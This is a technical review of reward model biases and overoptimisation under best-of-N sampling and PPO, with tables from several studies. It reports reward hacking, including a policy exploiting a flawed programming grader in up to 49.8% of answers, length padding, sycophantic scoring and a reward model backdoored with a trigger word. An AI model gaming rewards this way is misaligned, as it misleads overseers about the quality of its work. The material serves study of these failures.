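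A better test is to keep correctness fixed and vary only the length. Fein and colleagues did this with grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. For each problem they collected an incorrect solution, a concise correct one and a verbose correct one. The first two had similar average lengths, 184 and 171 words. The verbose version, which a language model produced by expanding the concise one, averaged 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should score the concise and verbose solutions above the incorrect one equally often. The table gives the share of problems on which each correct version scored higher than the incorrect one.

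| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, a model from 2023, prefers longer answers. It could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and it reached 83.7% accuracy on verbose correct solutions only because they were much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and AllenAI-Llama-8B did little better than guessing when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

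This design largely avoids the dispute about what people want, because no reasonable preference for brevity puts a wrong solution above a correct one. A reader may well prefer a short correct solution to a padded one, and a reward model that scores the short one higher is not making a mistake.

Only the verbose solutions had gone through an extra rewrite, so the rewriter's style may account for part of the change, which is the problem RATE addresses. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because correctness is most of what matters in a solution. For an open question such as how to plan a garden, a fair test would need one longer version with useful additions and another with only padding.

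The result also shows that a pooled correlation can mislead. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, all four models that penalised verbose solutions had a positive correlation between length and score, from 0.27 to 0.47. Someone who saw only those figures might try to reduce the models' preference for length further and make their errors on mathematics worse.

### Hedging, position, agreement and style

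Fein and colleagues tested the same five models for four other biases. Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions from four datasets on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | Spread of accuracy across answer positions (points) | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a right suggestion | Average correlation with model style |
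|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 15.0–27.7 | 63.3% | 60.2% | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8–7.6 | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 1.4–17.2 | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 2.0–9.2 | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.09 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 5.3–10.8 | 58.3% | 99.6% | 0.08 |

To measure the effect of hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. A sound reward model may score a hedged correct answer below a direct correct one, but it should still score it above a direct wrong one. Accuracy on this comparison fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

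Hedging was a disadvantage even for wrong answers, where doubt is appropriate. When two versions of a wrong answer differed only in the hedge, the direct one scored higher most of the time in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The four newer models also almost always penalised hedging on mathematics questions where they had ranked the answers incorrectly, so the penalty did not depend on whether they could judge the answer.

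Position bias means that the score depends on where the correct option appears in a list. Fein and colleagues placed the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn and calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions; the table gives its range over the four datasets. When they then listed the options in an ordinary sentence, DeBERTa did better with the correct option last, and the newer models generally did better with it first. The gap for Skywork-Llama-8B was 24 points on mathematics and zero on another dataset, so a bias measured on one kind of question may not appear on another.

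The sycophancy test added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer. It used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, so ignorance could not explain agreement with a wrong one. The models agreed with wrong suggestions in 24% to 63% of cases. They should have agreed with right suggestions every time, since they had already picked those answers, but Skywork-Llama-8B did so in only 89% of cases and DeBERTa in 60%. The added sentence must therefore have disturbed their scores in other ways too, and part of the measured sycophancy may be general sensitivity to a changed prompt.

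In the last test, on writing style, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under each of ten language models, compared with the other nine. They correlated this relative probability with the reward. The average correlations were weak, at about 0.1, but some individual ones were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The largest of these accounts for about 14% of the variation in reward ranks.

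Fein and colleagues describe this as contamination of the reward by style, but their test does not hold quality fixed, so text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may be better on average. The evidence for style bias is therefore weaker than the evidence for length or hedging bias, which came from pairs matched in content. If style bias is real, it will be hard to remove. Deleting a few directions from the reward model's internal state reduced the length, hedging and position biases, but Fein and colleagues consider sycophancy and style sensitivity too entangled with useful signals to remove this way.

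### Where reward models and people disagree

None of these tests measures whether people share the bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used RATE to create 100 pairs of responses in which one response had more of the feature, and collected three human judgements per pair. They compared the majority human choices with the scores of four reward models and the choices of three commercial language models acting as judges.

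On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For the reward models, disagreement exceeded 50% on vagueness and jargon and was lowest, at about 15%, on structure. Both the models and people strongly favoured structured responses. As discussed earlier, whether structure counts as spurious depends on whether developers want the trained model to follow that preference.

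The reward models picked sycophantic responses about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on roughly 40% of pairs. Two judges who each picked the sycophantic response half the time, independently of each other, would disagree on 50%. The reward models were therefore only a little better than chance at predicting which sycophantic responses people would pick.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the amount of each feature correlated with which response was chosen in their pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. They conclude that training can amplify small imbalances in the data. For example, in a sample of the training pairs in which only one response contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time.

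Some of this amplification comes from counting which response wins, regardless of the predicted probability. A reward model that fitted the 54.4% exactly would give jargon a bonus of ln(0.544 / 0.456) = 0.18 points. In pairs that differed only in jargon, the response with jargon would then win every time, even though the model's predicted probability was still 54.4%. The bonus can still do harm under optimisation, because at β = 0.1 it would multiply the probability of the response with jargon, relative to the plain one, by almost six.

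The human data in the comparison cover only 100 pairs per feature. All four reward models were trained on the same Skywork data, so the results may reflect that dataset more than reward models in general.

### Looking for unstable features inside the network

So far, researchers have had to think of a feature before they could test for it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead looks for signs of problems in the reward model's internal state. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts this state into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. This is meant to separate signals that are mixed together in the original state.

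The study starts from pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and alters them until the ranking flips. In one procedure, GPT-4o repeatedly rewords the parts of each response that most affect the score, until the worse response scores higher. Another adds a warning to the better response that it may be harmful and an assurance to the worse one that it is safe. A third uses a reward model deliberately corrupted so that a trigger word in the prompt reverses its preferences.

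For each internal feature, the study measures the absolute difference between the two responses in a pair. It calls a feature unstable if the average difference changes by more than a set threshold when the pairs are altered. A small classifier is then used to distinguish altered pairs from original ones by these differences. It was tested with the Llama-based Skywork-V2 reward model on pairs from a dataset of human judgements about harmlessness. For reworded pairs, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time with the sparse features and 50.9% with the raw internal state. For pairs with added warnings and assurances, it was right 93.9% of the time with the sparse features and 68.9% with the raw internal state.

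The sparse features clearly contain information that a small classifier cannot easily extract from the raw state, but they may not show why the ranking flipped. GPT-4o rewrote the altered pairs, so the classifier may partly be recognising GPT-4o's wording. Reworded pairs whose ranking did not flip would control for this. The experiment also includes only successful alterations, so its accuracy figures do not measure how often rankings flip in ordinary use.

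## Best-of-N sampling: selecting for quality and for error

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model with the biases described in the previous section. It uses the reward model only to select the highest-scoring of N answers, so the statistics of the largest of N scores explain most of its effects.

### Why the top score overstates quality

A reward model's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus a bias, which is any part of the score that does not reflect quality, such as a bonus for length. Suppose the bias averages zero over all the answers the policy writes, so the score of a randomly chosen answer is right on average. Best-of-N sampling picks the answer with the highest score, and a score can be high because the answer is good or because the bias is large. The picked answers therefore have a positive bias on average, and their scores overstate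 their quality.

A larger N increases the overstatement because a higher winning score usually includes a larger bias. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

### The KL divergence of best-of-N

How far do the selected answers move from the policy's ordinary ones? Rank all possible answers to a prompt by score, and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. An answer at percentile u wins only if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so best-of-N makes this answer N · u^(N−1) times as likely as the policy does. The ratio never exceeds N, even for the highest-scoring answer. Averaging its logarithm over the winning answers gives

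KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This comes to 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 5.91 nats at N = 1,000.

The formula is exact only if scores vary continuously and no two draws are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, correcting earlier papers that had treated it as exact in general. In their counterexample, a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula similarly overstates the divergence for real policies on questions that have one-word answers.

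For long answers the formula is usually accurate, because the policy rarely writes the same text twice. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. At N = 16, if no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats.

### A worked example with normal errors

Suppose quality and bias are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50. Quality and bias vary equally, so each accounts for half of this on average, or about 1.25. With an unbiased reward model, the winner's quality would average 1.77. Best-of-16 with the biased score therefore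 gives about the same average quality as best-of-6 with an unbiased one.

For independent normal variables, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that quality's share of the gain in score equals its share of the variance. This share does not depend on N, so quality and score keep rising together as N grows, both more and more slowly. The table shows averages for the winning answer, relative to a single draw.

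| N | KL (nats) | Score | Quality | Quality minus harm from bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −0.06 |

In this example, bias wastes some of the selection but doesn't make the answers worse, so the true reward flattens without falling. It falls only if bias does harm, as padding does once it starts to bury the useful part of an answer. If the harm is proportional to the bias, the true reward either always rises with N or always falls, depending on whether a unit of bias lowers the true reward by more than a unit of quality raises it. The true reward can rise and then fall only if the harm grows faster than the bias. The last column subtracts 0.4 times the square of the bias, as if answers of typical length were best and each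 further step away from that length did more harm than the last. The true reward then peaks near N = 20, and by N = 10,000 the selected answers are slightly worse than a single random draw, although their scores are higher than at any smaller N.

### Errors with heavy tails

The steady rise in quality depends on extreme values being very rare in a normal distribution. For an answer that scores 10 in the example above, quality 5 and bias 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as quality 0 and bias 10. Suppose the bias instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often. Quality 0 and bias 10 is then about 20,000 times as likely as an even split, so a very high score mostly indicates a very large error.

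Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. If the error is independent of quality, satisfies a slightly stronger version of this condition, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, then raising the minimum score eventually brings the average quality of the answers that reach it back down to the policy's ordinary average. Best-of-N with a very large N selects in nearly the same way, so its whole gain in quality eventually disappears, although its answers get no worse on average than the policy's ordinary ones.

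Best-of-N can still raise quality when the error has a heavier tail than quality does. If quality and bias are both normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the bias has the heavier tail, but a tenth of the gain in score still comes from higher quality. Best-of-16 raises quality by 0.56 on average, and a larger N raises it further. Kwa and colleagues also prove that quality rises without limit as N grows if quality has no upper limit and the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently light tail.

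Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, built on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found one so improbable that best-of-N would never draw it in practice. Using it just 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and newer reward models may behave differently.

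Light tails do not help if the error depends on quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, and the error is normal noise for mediocre answers and zero for very good and very bad ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores all go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and the gain from selection approaches zero as N grows. Spurious features can produce the same pattern. For example, if the longest answers are mostly padded and mediocre, a length bonus gives them the highest scores.

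### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They sampled 100,000 pairs of answers from a policy and labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family.

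The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e ≈ 2.72 times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL, so it declines more gradually relative to its peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

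Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. It then predicted new results well up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They computed these divergences with log N − (N − 1)/N. At N = 60,000, the condition for this expression to be accurate holds only if every answer has a probability far below one in four billion, which is plausible for long answers.

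The normal example helps explain the shape of the curves. Under the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, quality and bias in that example both rise by d. If the harm is h times the square of the bias, the true reward rises by d · (1 − h · d), which has the form of the best-of-N curve. In this reading, α reflects how much of the score's variation comes from quality, and β reflects how much damage the bias does. Gao and colleagues' interpretation is roughly similar. They attribute β mainly to scores that go wrong outside the training data, such as a length bonus that continues past the point where length helps. In related experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

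Length also illustrates a second mechanism, in which a common cause such as informativeness makes answers both better and longer. Selecting for length then gives longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to behave like independent noise, which makes selection less effective but doesn't make the curve turn down.

Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores, and α and β for best-of-N changed smoothly with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but reached its best gold score at almost the same KL.

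Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

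The experiment could not detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies. If the gold model rewards padding, padding counts as quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between labels and what people want. The measured decline shows how a proxy departs from its labels, but in a real system the labels could also be faulty.

### How much optimisation the data can support

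The 2022 study found that more comparisons led to better gold scores, but no clean formula for how much better. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Aouad and colleagues model the quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Even a perfect reward model then cannot gain more than σ√(2K) within a budget of K. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, contain no information about any others. The best of 2M normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log 2M). The full result also includes the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues construct a procedure that comes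 within a constant factor of these limits.

Improvement therefore grows slowly with data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%. The KL budget should grow in proportion to log M. For best-of-N, whose KL is close to log N − 1, the model's upper and lower bounds imply that a hundred times as many comparisons justify an N between ten and a hundred times as large.

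Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of these comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest gold score that any N up to 8,192 achieved. Over ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in this peak. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Plain log M fitted slightly better than √log M in two of the noisy settings and nearly as well in the rest, so the evidence that the peak grows slowly with M is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

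In this experiment, the datasets with more comparisons also had more varied prompts. The smallest came from two prompts and the largest from 1,000, so part of the improvement may be due to variety.

The theory does not cover errors that many answers share. It assumes that answers are independent, so a mistake about one has no bearing on another, and additional comparisons remove mistakes one by one. Choosing an answer that the data contain no information about yields average quality, so optimising past the limit brings no further gain but does no harm. A weight on length, by contrast, raises the scores of all long answers together, and more comparisons from the same source don't remove it, as in the earlier length example. In the normal example, the bias would keep its share of the score's variance however large M became, and if length also harmed the answer, the true reward would still start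 to fall.

Assuming independence also makes the theory too pessimistic in one respect, because a real reward model can learn a core feature such as correctness from some answers and apply it to others that no one has compared. The labels came from the gold model, as in the 2022 study, so the good fit doesn't show how well the law holds when annotators favour a spurious feature.

### Softer selection

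If the highest score is the one most likely to be inflated, a developer can rely on it less. Soft best-of-N draws N answers as before, then picks answer i with probability

exp(λ · rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ · rⱼ),

where rᵢ is its score and λ sets the sharpness of the selection. At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With three answers scoring 4, 3 and 2 and λ = 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

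Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that if scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence of soft best-of-N stays below λR however large N becomes. They also bound how far answers from ordinary and soft best-of-N fall short of the best possible ones. The bound for ordinary best-of-N depends on the reward model's largest error on any answer. For soft best-of-N, it depends on an average error that gives extra weight to large errors, plus a penalty for selecting less sharply. Softening therefore gives a better bound when the worst errors are much larger than typical ones, but a worse one when the reward model is accurate. These are upper limits, so the method with the better bound may not perform better in practice. In their experiment with a weak reward model, large values of N made answers worse, and softening reduced this effect.

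Choosing λ is difficult. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the best λ or N from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. For soft best-of-N, it finds the λ at which the proxy score and the true reward no longer correlate among the selected answers, because sharper selection then no longer raises the true reward. They tested the idea by reversing the relation between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of answers. From about N = 50, a well-chosen λ gave a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N did.

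HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose answers are good if their proxy score is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and bad otherwise. The chance of returning a good answer is 49% at N = 1, 92% at N = 5, 10% at N = 1,000 and nearly 100% at N = 100,000, so it has both a peak and a trough. The theorem holds if the average true reward rises and then falls with the proxy score, which is probably the common case. HedgeTune also needs true scores, from people or from a better and more expensive reward model, and the setting it chooses may stop being right when the prompts change.

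Choosing λ was also difficult in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that control robots from camera images and instructions, with separate scores for safety and task success. With 75 candidates per decision, no single value of λ worked best for both measures under every type of scoring error, and softening the selection brought only a modest improvement.

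### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how badly a small average error can affect best-of-N. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score over the policy's ordinary answers, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall from the best possible answers is at most

C/N + √N · ε,

where C is small if the policy already gives good answers a reasonable probability. C/N shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. √N · ε grows, because best-of-N can make a badly misjudged answer up to N times as likely.

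For example, suppose one answer in 100 gets an undeserved bonus of 0.5 and all other scores are correct. Then ε is only 0.05, and 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so an accuracy test would barely detect the problem. But a sample of 100 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one such answer, and the bonus will often be enough to get it selected. Huang and colleagues prove that losses on the scale of √N · ε, which the bound allows, do occur in some cases.

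Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer the weight

max(0, (score − τ) / γ),

where γ sets the degree of caution and the algorithm chooses the threshold τ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. The weight rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. On a scale from 0 to 1, no answer can become more than roughly 1/γ times as likely, however many candidates the algorithm draws. With a suitable γ, the shortfall is at most about √C · ε, which matches the best that any method can guarantee, and a larger N cannot push it above that bound. The ideal γ depends on C and ε, which developers don't know, so they have to tune it.

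Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N at N = 8,192 with the pessimistic method at its best γ. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because best-of-N might have done better with a smaller N.

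Softer selection and pessimistic selection both limit how strongly the reward model's errors affect the choice, but they leave the errors in the score. They protect best against large errors on rare answers, such as an inflated score for an extremely long one. If padding appears in half of the policy's answers and earns a moderate bonus, neither method can distinguish that bonus from a real difference in quality. In the normal example, soft selection still raises bias as much as quality.

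## PPO: how training moves towards what the score favours

PPO updates the policy after each round of scoring, and the updated policy writes the next batch of answers. Answers that were rare at the start can become common after several rounds, and later updates build on them. Best-of-N sampling draws every candidate from the same unchanged policy, so a larger N only turns up more of that policy's unusual answers.

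### Length over many rounds

Take the earlier reward model that adds 0.405 points per 100 tokens and ignores everything else. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and β = 0.1. In an idealised version of training, each round multiplies the probability of every answer by

exp( r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] )

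and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The policy starts out equal to the reference policy, so there is no penalty in the first round, and the average answer grows by 40.5 tokens. After that the penalty works against length. Once the average answer is m × 100 tokens longer than at the start, each further 100 tokens brings a net reward of only

0.405 − 0.1 · m.

The average answer is 264 tokens longer after ten rounds and 356 tokens longer after twenty. Growth stops at m = 4.05, or about 405 extra tokens, where the net reward for length is zero. This end point is the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, and its KL divergence is 4.05²/2 ≈ 8.2 nats.

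The share of answers at least 300 tokens longer than average rises from about one in 740 in the first round to more than a third after ten rounds. Half of the final policy's answers reach a length that the reference policy reaches about once in 39,000 attempts.

Best-of-16 on length alone adds about 177 tokens, and best-of-N would need more than 20,000 candidates to add 405. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, whereas the KL-regularised objective has no such fixed cap. At its optimum here, an answer 600 tokens above the original average becomes about ten million times as likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that best-of-N weights an answer by its rank among the policy's answers, while the KL-regularised optimum weights it by the exponential of its score. Doubling the length bonus would therefore leave best-of-N's choices unchanged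 but would move the KL-regularised optimum from 405 extra tokens to 810.

In practice, PPO only approximates this optimum. It learns from the answers it samples, so it may never find a high-scoring answer that differs completely from anything the policy writes. It can easily learn to write longer answers because slightly longer answers score slightly higher, so it can move from ordinary answers to extreme ones in small steps. PPO may also use more KL than the exact solution to make the same change, as reinforcement learning did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

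### What the KL penalty limits

The KL penalty charges for changes in the probability of answers, whatever the reason for the change. Suppose the score also adds 0.405 points for each standard deviation of quality, and quality is independent of length. At β = 0.1, the optimum then raises quality by 4.05 standard deviations along with the 405 tokens of length. Doubling β halves both. For independent, normally distributed features, the shift in each one is

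weight × variance / β,

so β changes the size of every shift but not the ratio between them.

A stronger penalty can still improve the answers if the harm from length grows faster than length itself, as in the earlier best-of-N example. A well-chosen β can then stop training before the harm outweighs the gain, but it cannot remove the extra length while keeping the gain in quality.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with a flawed grader for programming tasks. The grader accepted any program that defined its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. Without regularisation, the model exploited this flaw in up to 49.8% of its answers. A stronger KL penalty reduced the cheating, but it also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model's, so most of the useful learning was lost too. The reward came from a program rather than a learned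 reward model, but the penalty works the same way with both.

### How fast the policy learns

PPO can only learn from differences between scores. If all of the policy's answers to a prompt score the same, the outcome never beats or falls short of expectations, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences by the reward variance, which is the variance of the score over the current policy's answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

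(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is therefore ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy.

A reward model can have this problem even if it ranks every pair correctly, because the gaps between its scores can be tiny. Razin and colleagues built such a model by compressing the scores of ArmoRM, the reward model they used as the true reward. They compared it with ordinary proxies on a common scale by using each to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The compressed model had perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11. One of the proxies had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The true reward rose much more slowly under the compressed model than under less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on a proxy raised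 the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the proxies can lose this advantage, because the true reward levels off sooner under them and may fall.

After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate but slow, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy usually matters. The experiments used GRPO and a similar method called RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others to the same prompt. The theory covers policy-gradient methods in general, but assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It probably carries over to PPO, although PPO's clipping and the rescaling of rewards could change the size of the effect.

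Spurious features also contribute to reward variance. In the running example, length alone gives the score a variance of 0.405² ≈ 0.16. On an easy prompt, where nearly all answers are correct, correctness adds little variance, and length may account for most of the differences in score that training acts on. A fast rise in the proxy reward is therefore not evidence that the reward model is good. Razin and colleagues found that, of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but its low accuracy kept it from producing the largest gain in true reward.

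### How much of PPO's gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much PPO depended on length. They trained policies based on Llama-7B, an early open model, with three preference datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes as the measure of preference, and the study used 100,000 pairs from it. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one from a prompt for a helpful answer and the other from a prompt for an unhelpful one.

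PPO made answers longer on all three datasets. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each group. The average gain within groups is the part of the reward increase that a shift towards longer answers cannot explain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
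| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain that length does not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with a KL penalty three times as strong | 15% | 57% | 19% |
| Correlation of length and score among answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
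| Training preference for the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT had the weakest preference for length, with the longer response winning only 55.7% of the comparisons. Yet longer answers accounted for 98% of its gain in reward, the largest share of the three. The correlation between length and the reward model's score was a better predictor of the share of the gain due to length, and the two rose together across the datasets.

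The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks, because few answers from before standard PPO were similar in length to those from after it. The run with the stronger KL penalty allows a better comparison, and length still explained 85% of its gain. On Stack, answers were close to the maximum length from the start, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more. The method also counts any improvement that comes only with longer answers, such as an extra explanation, as an effect of length, so part of the gain attributed to length may come from useful content.

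The stronger penalty reduced the average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, but had little effect on length on the other two datasets. The resulting policies won only 43% to 45% of comparisons against standard PPO. The share of the gain due to length fell substantially on WebGPT, fell slightly on Stack and rose on RLCD. In the idealised example, this share would stay constant because the features are independent. Real features are not independent, but the penalty did not remove the dependence on length on any of the three datasets.

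Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |.

It peaks at a target length L, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with answers from the starting policy. The table gives the win rate of each method, with average length in brackets.

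| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting policy | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned one, although it ignores content. Simulated annotators may favour long answers, but this cannot explain the whole result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, PPO with the length reward and the KL penalty won more often than two methods that produced longer answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers more naturally, for example by adding description. Training for length can therefore improve answers when the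 starting policy writes too little. The learned reward models added surprisingly little to that improvement, at least by this measure.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tracked answer length during PPO with an ordinary reward model and found that it grew throughout training. Answers became about 35% longer with one starting model, but only 2% to 8% longer with two others. On a summarisation task, removing the KL penalty raised the average length from 51 tokens to 220. As judged by GPT-4, the run with the penalty had a win rate of 58%, compared with 42% for the run without it.

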